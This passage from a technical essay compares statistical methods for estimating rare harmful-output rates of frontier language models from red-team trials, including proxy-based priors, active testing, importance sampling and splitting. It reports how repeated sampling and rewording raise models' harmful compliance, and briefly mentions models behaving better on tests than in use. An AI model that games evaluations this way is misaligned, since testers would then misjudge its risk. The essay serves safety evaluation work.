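where B is the beta function. No other result is as likely, so the check gives 100%, the strongest agreement possible. A single failure would bring it down to 1.4% and count as a conflict. The check's power, its chance of detecting that the proxy is wrong, is therefore just the chance of seeing at least one failure:

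| True frontier rate | Chance of a failure in 300 trials | Trials for a 95% chance of one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (proxy correct) | 3% | 29,956 |
| 0.05% | 14% | 5,990 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 598 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

If the true rate is 0.1%, ten times the proxy's, there is a 74% chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials, compared with 97% if the proxy is right. The likelihood ratio between the two is only 0.76. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the true rate was 0.1% should still think there is a 16% chance after 300 trials without a failure. It takes 2,995 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and a tester who could run that many would have much less need for a proxy.

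Other checks don't solve this. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) proposes a check that measures how far the data move the prior. With a flat prior, this check reports a conflict whenever the failure count is close to zero. After 300 trials without a failure, it would therefore flag the flat prior, which is the least informative prior, while Box's check finds nothing wrong with the prior based on the proxy.

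Even when a conflict between the proxy and the frontier trials does appear in the data, the posterior barely reflects it. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) discusses this insensitivity in conjugate priors, the family that includes the Beta prior for a harm rate. Suppose a proxy rate of 0.01% counts for 10,000 trials, which is one synthetic failure, and the frontier model then fails five times in 300 trials. On the log-odds scale, the posterior is Beta(6, 10,294), with a mean of 0.058% and a 95% limit of 0.10%, although the failure rate in the frontier trials alone was 1.7%. The posterior would be the same if the proxy and the frontier trials had both had a rate of 0.058%, because it depends only on the total counts.

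### Mixing the proxy's prior with a vague one

Medical statisticians often deal with this by using a *robust mixture prior*. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, describe it as a weighted average of an informative prior, built from outside data, and a vaguer one:

$$\pi(\theta)=w\,\pi_{\text{proxy}}(\theta)+(1-w)\,\pi_{\text{vague}}(\theta).$$

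Here w is the probability, before the trials, that the proxy is relevant. The data then update it to

$$\tilde w=\frac{w\,m_{\text{proxy}}}{w\,m_{\text{proxy}}+(1-w)\,m_{\text{vague}}},$$

where each m is the probability that the corresponding prior gave to the observed result. If the proxy's prior predicts the result badly, its share falls and the vague prior takes over.

Suppose a tester puts 80% on the proxy's Beta(0.01, 99.99) and 20% on a flat prior. The proxy's prior gives 300 trials without a failure a probability of 98.6%. The flat prior gives each possible number of failures from 0 to 300 the same probability, 1/301, or 0.33%. The proxy's share therefore becomes

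$$\tilde w=\frac{0.8\times0.986}{0.8\times0.986+0.2\times0.0033}=99.9\%.$$

The 20% mixture weight meant as protection has shrunk to less than 0.1%. The posterior mean is 0.0028%, 36 times lower than a true rate of 0.1%, and the 95% upper limit is 0.0009%. Without the mixture, the mean would have been 0.0025% and the upper limit 0.0008%.

The mixture works better when there are failures, especially if the proxy has a large weight. The table has the proxy's share for two values of τ and, for the larger one, the posterior mean with and without the mixture:

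| Frontier failures in 300 | Proxy's share, τ = 100 | Proxy's share, τ = 10,000 | Mean, τ = 10,000, no mixture | Mean, τ = 10,000, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.010% | 0.010% |
| 1 | 90% | 97% | 0.019% | 0.038% |
| 2 | 77% | 50% | 0.029% | 0.51% |
| 3 | 63% | 3% | 0.039% | 1.29% |

With τ = 10,000, three failures cut the proxy's share of the mixture to almost nothing. With τ = 100 the share falls slowly, but this matters less because the data already outweigh such a weak prior. Surprisingly, the proxy's share is still above its initial 80% after one failure, even though one failure counts as a conflict under Box's check. The share falls below 80% only after a second failure, and a model with a 0.1% harm rate produces two or more failures in 300 trials less than 4% of the time.

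The flat prior causes this because it spreads its probability over rates up to 100%, so it predicts any small number of failures badly. Weru and colleagues warn that making the vague component too dispersed gives more posterior weight to the informative one, an effect known as Lindley's paradox. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) shows that for normally distributed data, the paradox comes from fixing the mixture weight without regard to how dispersed the vague component is. The weight and the dispersion have to be chosen together. In this example, the flat prior would need a starting weight of almost 99% to keep a weight of 20% after the trials.

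A better second component describes how the proxy might plausibly be wrong. Beta(1, 999), for instance, has a mean of 0.1%. If it starts with the same 20% weight, it still has 16% after the 300 trials, and the 95% upper limit is 0.10% instead of 0.0009%. The trial data are the same, so this hundredfold increase comes entirely from the tester's judgement about which harm rates are plausible if the proxy is wrong.

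Setting the weight automatically can make matters worse. One method in *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) adds only enough of the vague prior to remove any conflict between the proxy's prior and the data. With no failures there is no conflict, so the method gives the proxy's prior full weight. That is sensible when there is enough data to expose a bad prior, but 300 red-team trials of a rare harm don't provide enough.

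### Testing the proxy on other harms and other models

When a harm is too rare to test the proxy on directly, testers may still be able to check the proxy on a related, more common harm. Suppose the proxy fails 2% of the time on the related harm. If the frontier model has the same rate, it should fail about 6 times in 300 trials, and if its rate is three times as high, about 18 times. A tester who treats 11 or more failures as a warning will catch the threefold difference 97% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 4%. For a rare harm at 0.01%, a threefold error raises the chance of seeing any failure in 300 trials only from 3% to 9%.

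The check's reliability depends on how closely the two harms are related. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), five open models kept roughly the same safety ranking across different kinds of harm, with an average correlation of 0.68 between kinds. But their compliance rates ranged from 0% for Llama 3.3 on requests about environmental crimes to 100% for Mistral Nemo on requests to design surveillance. So testing a related harm can help reveal whether a proxy is generally too safe or too unsafe, but a proxy that passes may still have the wrong rate for poisons.

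Past pairs of models provide a different kind of check, because they show how often a proxy's rate was wrong and by how much. Statisticians who borrow from several earlier trials use a *meta-analytic-predictive prior*, which Weru and colleagues describe as a prediction for a new study based on a joint analysis of the old ones. A developer could do the same with the log ratios of frontier rates to proxy rates. If those ratios average zero and have a sample standard deviation of s over k pairs, the upper 95% limit for the next log ratio is

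$$t_{k-1}\,s\,\sqrt{1+\frac1k},$$

where t is the 95th percentile of Student's t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. This assumes roughly normal log ratios.

If s is 0.76, the spread across categories between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the tester knows that this is the true spread, allowing for a frontier rate 3.5 times the proxy's is enough. If the tester has to estimate the spread from past pairs, the allowance should be 4.3 times with ten pairs and 13 times with only three. For a proxy rate of 0.01%, the 13-fold allowance gives a limit of 0.13%, which covers a true rate of 0.1%. The smaller allowances give limits of 0.035% and 0.043%, which don't cover it.

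Noise in the measured ratios would make their spread look wider than it is. The bigger risk is that the next model is unlike the earlier ones. The first model large enough to exploit a scoring flaw, or the effect of a new training method, could not have been predicted from the earlier pairs. If the same judge scored every model, comparing the pairs also can't show which harmful outputs the judge missed.

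### Putting the doubt into the model

The tester can also write the possible error into the model as a *discrepancy term*:

$$\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}=\log\frac{q}{1-q}+\delta,\qquad \delta\sim\mathrm{Normal}(0,s^2).$$

This has the same form as the common shift across harm categories, but here δ applies to a single category and its width comes from outside the trials. The commensurate prior, which Weru and colleagues list among the standard borrowing methods, uses a similar idea. A discrepancy term directly sets how wrong the proxy could be, whereas the weight τ does so only indirectly, since the same τ allows much larger errors when q is small.

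With q = 0.01%, 300 trials without a failure lower the upper limit only slightly, from 0.07% to about 0.06%, for a tester who is 95% sure that the proxy is within a factor of 10. For a tester who allows a factor of 30, the limit falls from 0.17% to about 0.10%. The normal distribution also makes errors in both directions equally likely. If the proxy probably lacks skills that the frontier model has, δ should have a positive mean or a longer upper tail.

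Engineers who assess safety-critical software sometimes avoid choosing a full prior. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor states a few beliefs and then uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the most pessimistic answer. For example, a tester might claim only to be 90% sure that θ is at most 0.02%, and ask how probable it is that θ is 0.1% or more. In the worst case, the 90% sits at exactly 0.02% and the remaining 10% sits at exactly 0.1%. After 300 trials without a failure, the answer is

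$$\frac{0.1\times0.999^{300}}{0.1\times0.999^{300}+0.9\times0.9998^{300}}=8.0\%.$$

The trials have reduced the doubt from 10% to 8%, and reducing it to 5% would take 934 trials. This reduction is much smaller than the one a mixture with a flat prior gives, and it doesn't depend on the shape of the prior.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) found that demonstrating a given reliability after a few failures took roughly ten times as many tests with a conservative prior as with a Beta prior. The tester also still has to justify the 90%. Some applications of the method rely on evidence that the new system is no worse than the old one, which is in doubt when the proxy's rate may be too low.

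### A table of upper limits

Whichever method a tester prefers, readers should be able to see how much of the result comes from the proxy. The simplest way is to repeat the calculation for several values of q and τ. These are the 95% upper limits after 300 trials without a failure, using the Jeffreys baseline:

| Proxy rate q | τ = 0 | τ = 100 | τ = 1,000 | τ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.64% | 0.48% | 0.17% | 0.038% |
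| 0.1% | 0.64% | 0.54% | 0.30% | 0.16% |
| 1% | 0.64% | 0.97% | 1.25% | 1.14% |

The limits differ by a factor of more than 30, although every cell uses the same frontier trials. If the true rate is 0.1%, a proxy rate of 0.01% puts the limit below it once τ passes about 2,100. A tester reporting 0.038% therefore has to defend both the proxy's rate and giving it the weight of 10,000 frontier trials. If the only argument for that weight is that no failures appeared, the limit to report is 0.64%, or the classical 0.99%, which needs no prior.

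The range of q should include rates well above the proxy's measured rate, since the sampling error in that measurement is usually the smallest part of the uncertainty. The table can't account for errors that affect every cell. If the judge catches only half of the harmful outputs and raises no false alarms, every limit in the table should be about twice as high, provided that the judge misses the same share for both models. If the frontier model behaves better on tests than in use, the limits apply only to its behaviour on tests.

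## Other ways to use a cheaper model or reach rare failures

A catalytic prior carries any error in the proxy's failure rate into the estimate, and a few hundred frontier trials can't correct that error if none of them produces a failure. Some other methods use a cheaper model without needing its rate to be right. Others need no proxy because they make the frontier model's own rare failures easier to observe. Both kinds have their own requirements, and most of these methods have problems when the frontier model has shown no failures.

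### Correcting the proxy on shared prompts

*Prediction-powered inference* averages the proxy's predictions over many prompts, then corrects that average using a smaller set of prompts that the tester has run on both models. Let f(X) be the proxy's prediction for prompt X, which can simply be its own result (1 or 0), and let Y be the frontier model's result. With N prompts for the proxy and n shared prompts, the estimate is

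$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(\tilde X_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i-f(X_i)\big).$$

For a fairly mild harm, the proxy might fail on 6% of 20,000 prompts. On 200 prompts given to both models, the proxy fails 14 times (7%) and the frontier model 8 times (4%). The frontier model's rate is 3 points lower on these shared prompts, so its estimated rate on all the prompts is 6% − 3% = 3%. This is lower than the 4% from the frontier trials alone because the proxy failed more often on the shared prompts than overall, which suggests that the shared prompts happened to be harder than average.

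The proxy doesn't have to be calibrated to the frontier model. If it fails twice as often, the extra failures raise the first average and, in expectation, lower the correction by the same amount, so the estimate is unbiased as long as both sets of prompts come from the same distribution. A quantity like this, which cancels on average but removes some of the noise, is called a *control variate*. Simulation researchers have used control variates for decades.

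Leaving out the correction is risky. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), intervals from uncorrected predictions missed the true value in every test on several scientific datasets. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), treating predictions as real observations also produces too many false positives.

The correction adds noise of its own. Li and Ignatiadis give the variance as

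$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}[f(X)]}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}[Y-f(X)]}{n},$$

and if the two models fail on different prompts, this can be larger than the variance from the frontier trials alone. The usual remedy is to multiply every f by a constant λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a good choice never does worse than the frontier trials alone. But the tester has to estimate the best λ from the same few trials. *No Free Lunch* (2025) works out the cost for normally distributed outcomes. If the predictions and outcomes are uncorrelated, estimating λ always makes the result worse. If they are correlated, it helps only above a minimum sample size.

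With a very large N and the best λ, the method multiplies the effective number of frontier trials by 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results on the same prompt. Suppose both models have a harm rate of 0.2% and the proxy also fails on half of the prompts where the frontier model fails. Then ρ is about 0.5, and 200 frontier trials give as much information as about 266 would without the proxy.

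Rare harms also limit ρ. When both models' results are scored 0 or 1, ρ² can't exceed roughly the smaller harm rate divided by the larger. If the frontier model's rate is 0.02% and the proxy's is 0.2%, 200 trials with the proxy are at most as informative as 222 without it, even if the proxy fails on every prompt where the frontier model fails. So a badly calibrated proxy doesn't make the estimate worse here, but it improves it only slightly.

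A catalytic prior has the opposite strengths. Suppose the frontier model fails at random on 0.2% of trials, whatever the prompt, and the proxy's rate is also 0.2%. Prediction-powered inference gains nothing from the proxy, because the proxy can't help predict which prompts will fail. Li and Ignatiadis point out that the plain average of the predictions would be almost exactly right in such a case. A catalytic prior can use that average, but only if we trust that the two rates agree.

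### What the correction does with no frontier failures

Now take the rare harm from the earlier worked example, with 40 proxy failures in 20,000 prompts and no frontier failures in 200. The estimate depends entirely on how often the proxy happened to fail on the shared prompts:

| Proxy failures on the 200 shared prompts | Chance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 27% | −0.3% |
| 2 or more | 6% | −0.8% or lower |

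Replacing negative estimates with zero biases the results upward, even though a true harm rate can't be negative. If the frontier model could never fail, the estimates in the table would correctly average zero, but they would average 0.13% after this replacement.

The top row is in a way worse, because its interval looks reasonable. Neither model failed on any shared prompt, so the measured variance of the correction is zero, and the standard 95% interval of 0.14% to 0.26% reflects only the sampling error in the proxy's rate. If the two models had the same rate but failed on unrelated prompts, the true standard error would be about 0.45 percentage points, 14 times what the tester would report.

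Tuning λ doesn't help if every frontier result is 0. The measured covariance between the frontier and proxy results is then also 0, so the best λ appears to be 0 and the estimate goes back to 0. As with a mixture prior, the trials can correct the proxy only if they contain some failures.

### Cheap signals about the frontier model's own outputs

*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, August 2026) extended the idea to several uncalibrated signals at once. Its method estimates a model's accuracy at each level of some feature, such as the difficulty of a maths problem, with only a few correct labels. It subtracts from each signal that signal's average at that level. The remainder averages zero, so adding any multiple of it can't bias the estimate. The method then fits the multiples separately at each level to remove as much noise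 as possible.

They tested three models on eight benchmarks of 500 questions each, with 50, 100 or 200 labels. The signals included Claude Opus 4.6's scores for each answer, comparisons with other models' answers and the tested model's own stated confidence. On average, the method cut squared error 5.5-fold compared with using the labels alone, while the next best method cut it 2.6-fold. The method did best in all 72 combinations of model, benchmark and number of labels. Two existing versions of prediction-powered inference did worse than using the labels alone, though Zhang and colleagues had to adapt one of them to this task.

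The 5.5-fold gain is for estimating accuracy on the same 500 questions. For the wider population that the questions came from, the paper's formula limits the gain to 2.5-fold with 200 labels, because the 500 questions are only a sample. The outcome measured, a correct answer, was also common rather than rare.

A more basic limit for red-teaming is that most of these signals describe the tested model's own answers, so the tester must run that model on every question. The approach therefore reduces the number of labels needed but not the number of trials. It would suit a developer who can generate plenty of frontier outputs but can't afford experts to judge them. An outside tester who pays for each frontier trial would gain much less.

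### Letting the proxy choose the prompts

In *active testing*, a small model (the *surrogate*) scores every prompt in a large pool, and the tester runs or labels the ones most likely to reveal errors. This makes failures more common in the sample than in the pool, so the tester has to reweight them. If prompt i has probability pᵢ of selection at each of n draws from a pool of N, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i}\frac{Y_i}{N p_i}.$$

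If a prompt was ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be under random selection, its result counts for a tenth as much.

Suppose the frontier model would fail on 20 of 20,000 prompts (0.1%), and the proxy flags 1,000 prompts as risky, including 16 of those 20. A tester who splits 200 trials evenly between flagged and unflagged prompts has an 80% chance of seeing at least one failure, compared with 18% if all 200 prompts were chosen at random. The typical error in the estimated failure rate falls from 0.22 to 0.15 percentage points. Most of the remaining error comes from the four failures the proxy didn't flag, because each one found would count 19 times as much as a flagged failure.

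Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, got a similar improvement on real models. They estimated the average prediction error of language models on text-classification tasks, such as telling positive from negative film reviews. Using a surrogate model to choose which examples to label typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50%, with a median of 32%. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well for a target ten times its size, and a 4-billion-parameter surrogate from another developer also worked. The surrogate saw a few labelled examples at the start and needed no further updates. The tester also didn't have to run the target on the whole pool, which matters when running the target is the main expense.

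On the film reviews, a 70-billion-parameter surrogate did badly for one target, and Berrada and colleagues traced this to wrong labels in the dataset. A search for surprising results will also turn up the judge's mistakes.

If none of the 200 trials produces a failure, active testing estimates a failure rate of zero, and its guaranteed upper limit is looser than with random prompts. Only 100 of the trials covered the unflagged 95% of the pool, so the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 2.8% instead of 1.49%. A tighter limit requires trusting the proxy's flags.

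A tester who only wants to find and fix failures can drop the reweighting. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this for self-driving cars, a robot arm and a four-legged robot. Each system had a stand-in that was cheaper to test, usually a simulation. The method uses the few tests already run on the real system to correct the stand-in's results, then picks the next batch, favouring scenarios unlike those already covered. It found up to twice as many failures as random testing and other adaptive methods, including severe ones that the others missed. The share of these tests that fail isn't a harm rate, because the method picks scenarios for their chance of failing.

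### Rare outputs to a single prompt

The methods so far spread trials across different prompts. A model that nearly always refuses a prompt may still comply once in 10,000 attempts, and a popular product could receive that prompt more than 10,000 times.

*Importance sampling* measures such probabilities by drawing outputs from a different model that fails more often. If p(x) is the probability of output x under the target and r(x) its probability under the other model, then

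$$P(\text{harm})=\mathrm{E}_{x\sim r}\left[\frac{p(x)}{r(x)}\,h(x)\right],$$

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. For example, if the other model's outputs are harmful 20% of the time and the ratio p/r averages 1/2,000 over those harmful outputs, the target's harm probability is 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. Five hundred samples would contain about 100 harmful outputs to average over, while 500 samples from the target would contain 0.05. The other model is a kind of proxy, but the tester can correct its bias exactly, because both probabilities are known for every output.

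In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used copies of each target model altered to refuse less often. They estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling to get matching estimates.

They also sampled five small open models directly, 10,000 times on each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the figure rose from 1% to 27%. More sampling can also change which model looks safer. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B at first, but to more of them after about 1,000 samples per request.

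Wording mattered even more. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, with no attempt at a jailbreak. Some rewordings changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised Phi-4's probability of harm from about 1 in a million to 19%. To estimate θ, a tester would therefore have to repeat the procedure for many prompts.

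The method also needs much more access than a proxy does. The tester must know the probability that each model assigns to every token (a word or piece of a word) in each output, and Angell and colleagues needed the model's weights to make the altered copies. Developers and anyone with an open-weight model have this access, but customers of a closed frontier model usually don't. The experiments covered single questions to models without a separate reasoning step.

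The altered copy also has to fail in the same ways as the target. If the copy almost never produces the target's most likely harmful output, a typical run will miss that output and the estimate will be too low. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) found that reweighting was the more accurate method when failures took a single form, such as one insecure line of code, but that its estimates were sometimes far off when failures took several forms.

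An alternative is to measure the failure in an altered version of the model where it is common, estimate from the same outputs how fast the rate changes as the alteration weakens, and extrapolate back to the original model. With about 1,000 labelled outputs, this method could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. It requires the complete next-token probabilities of the model both before and after safety training, and it assumes that the trend measured in the altered version continues all the way back to the original model.

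### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

*Splitting* breaks one very unlikely event into a series of more likely ones. If reaching a harmful output takes five stages, and one in ten attempts at each stage succeeds, the overall probability is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. A tester can estimate the success rate at each stage from a few hundred attempts, discarding those that fail and copying those that succeed to supply the next stage.

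Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply this to text as the model writes it. At set points, they group the partial outputs and copy the ones that seem to be heading towards harm. The copies share the original's probability weight, so the estimate is unbiased however the outputs are grouped, and a poor grouping only makes it noisier. The unaltered model writes all the text, but the best grouping used the model's internal activations, so the method also requires more than ordinary customer access.

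On three kinds of harmful request to Llama 3.1 8B, Liu and colleagues' estimates were off by 14%, 16% and 26%, compared with 31%, 44% and 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues with the same number of samples. The largest of these errors came from the rarest case, where the reference rate of 0.25% was based on only about 25 failures. Liu and colleagues also show that their samples remain usable if the tester later broadens the definition of harm. In one test, reusing samples from the altered-model method gave an estimate 58% too low, while reusing their own samples gave estimates within a few percent for most groupings.

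An unbiased estimator can still be unreliable in a single run. For a failure with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the better versions of the estimator gave an estimate of zero in 3% to 9% of runs. The standard deviation between runs was larger than the probability itself, and the best version was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling.

Zero estimates also make methods hard to compare, because scores such as the log score penalise them infinitely. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a score that stays finite at zero and lets the tester decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Parulekar and Liu used it to compare methods on very small models, with events as rare as 1 in a billion. Their splitting method had less bias and usually scored better when both errors counted about equally, but a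 rival method that tends to overestimate scored better when underestimates counted for much more, as safety testers would probably want.

### Extrapolating to more queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use tests of 1,000 prompts to predict how likely the worst of 100,000 prompts is to produce a harmful output. They measure this probability for each tested prompt, even if none of its sampled outputs was harmful. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest probabilities, on a scale where extreme-value theory predicts a straight line. The line implies that −log Q(n) follows a power law in n, where Q(n) is the probability of a harmful output exceeded by only one in n prompts.

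Suppose Q is 1 in 100 million for n = 100 and 1 in a million for n = 1,000. The magnitude of its base-10 logarithm has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with every tenfold increase in n, the worst of 100,000 prompts will have a probability of about 1 in 2,400.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their misuse tests, the average error on a logarithmic scale was about 50-fold for the worst query, and about a third of those forecasts were too low. When they used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one harmful output from a much larger number, the average error was about 20-fold. They also used the forecasts to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for writing the attacks, and chose the better one 63% of the time.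 Always making the more common choice would have been right 54% of the time.

Most of these tests used token probabilities for one specific harmful output, which takes little compute but misses every other wording of the same content. A smaller test instead counted harmful outputs in repeated samples. When fewer than ten prompts had produced any, the researchers had to raise the number of samples per prompt from 100 to 500. Both approaches assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which won't hold when attackers adapt to the model.

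Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, predict how many prompts will succeed at least once in k attempts. Earlier researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the success rate and of k, but the data points aren't independent, and some fits predicted success rates above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that each prompt's rate comes from a Beta distribution and fit that distribution to the counts. They also make more attempts on the prompts with the fewest successes so far. On jailbreaks, mathematics and programming problems, their predictions were the closest to the results of 10,000 real attempts per prompt.

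The share of prompts that fail at least once in k attempts depends heavily on how much failure rates vary between prompts. If every prompt fails 0.1% of the time, 63% will fail at least once in 1,000 attempts. If the average is still 0.1% but the rates follow a Beta(0.05, 49.95) distribution, with a few risky prompts and many safe ones, only 14% will. But if no prompt fails in testing, the best-fitting distribution puts every rate at zero and predicts no failures for any k.

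### Comparison with the catalytic prior

| Method | Access to the frontier model | Main cost | Main assumption | Estimate after no frontier failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalytic prior | Outputs | Many proxy trials | The proxy's rate is close to the frontier model's | Positive, but largely set by the prior |
| Prediction-powered inference | Outputs | Many proxy trials, plus shared prompts | Shared prompts are a random sample | The proxy's rate, a negative rate or zero |
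| Active testing | Outputs | Scoring a large pool of prompts | Every prompt has a known chance of selection | Zero |
| Importance sampling | Token probabilities, usually weights | Hundreds of outputs per prompt | The altered model can fail in all the same ways | Positive if the altered model fails |
| Splitting | Partial outputs, often activations | Hundreds to thousands of outputs per prompt | Partial outputs show where harm is likely | Zero if no path reaches harm |
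| Extrapolation | Token probabilities or many repeated outputs | Measuring each prompt's probability | The trend continues, and the prompts stay similar | Positive from token probabilities, zero from counts |

An outside tester who can only send prompts to the frontier model can use only the methods in the first three rows, plus extrapolation from repeated outputs. (Replaying real conversations also needs only outputs, but many of them.) Of these methods, only the catalytic prior reliably gives a positive estimate after a run with no failures, because it assumes what the others are meant to measure. If the tester expects at least a few failures, active testing is probably the better use of a proxy, because a wrong proxy then makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

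A developer has much better options in importance sampling and splitting, which use information from the frontier model itself and so don't depend on a cheaper model resembling it. Apart from extrapolation, they are the only methods here that can estimate the probability of a one-in-10,000 output without tens of thousands of samples. Their weakness is covering many prompts, which a proxy does well. A developer could use the proxy to choose risky prompts from a large pool, use importance sampling to estimate the frontier model's probability of a harmful output on each one, and then reweight the results as in active testing.

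Outside testers can use importance sampling too, if the proxy is an open-weight model. This would help a little when the proxy never fails in 20,000 trials, because they could replace the proxy rate of zero with a small measured rate. At a prior weight of 100, though, the upper limit would still depend almost entirely on the baseline.
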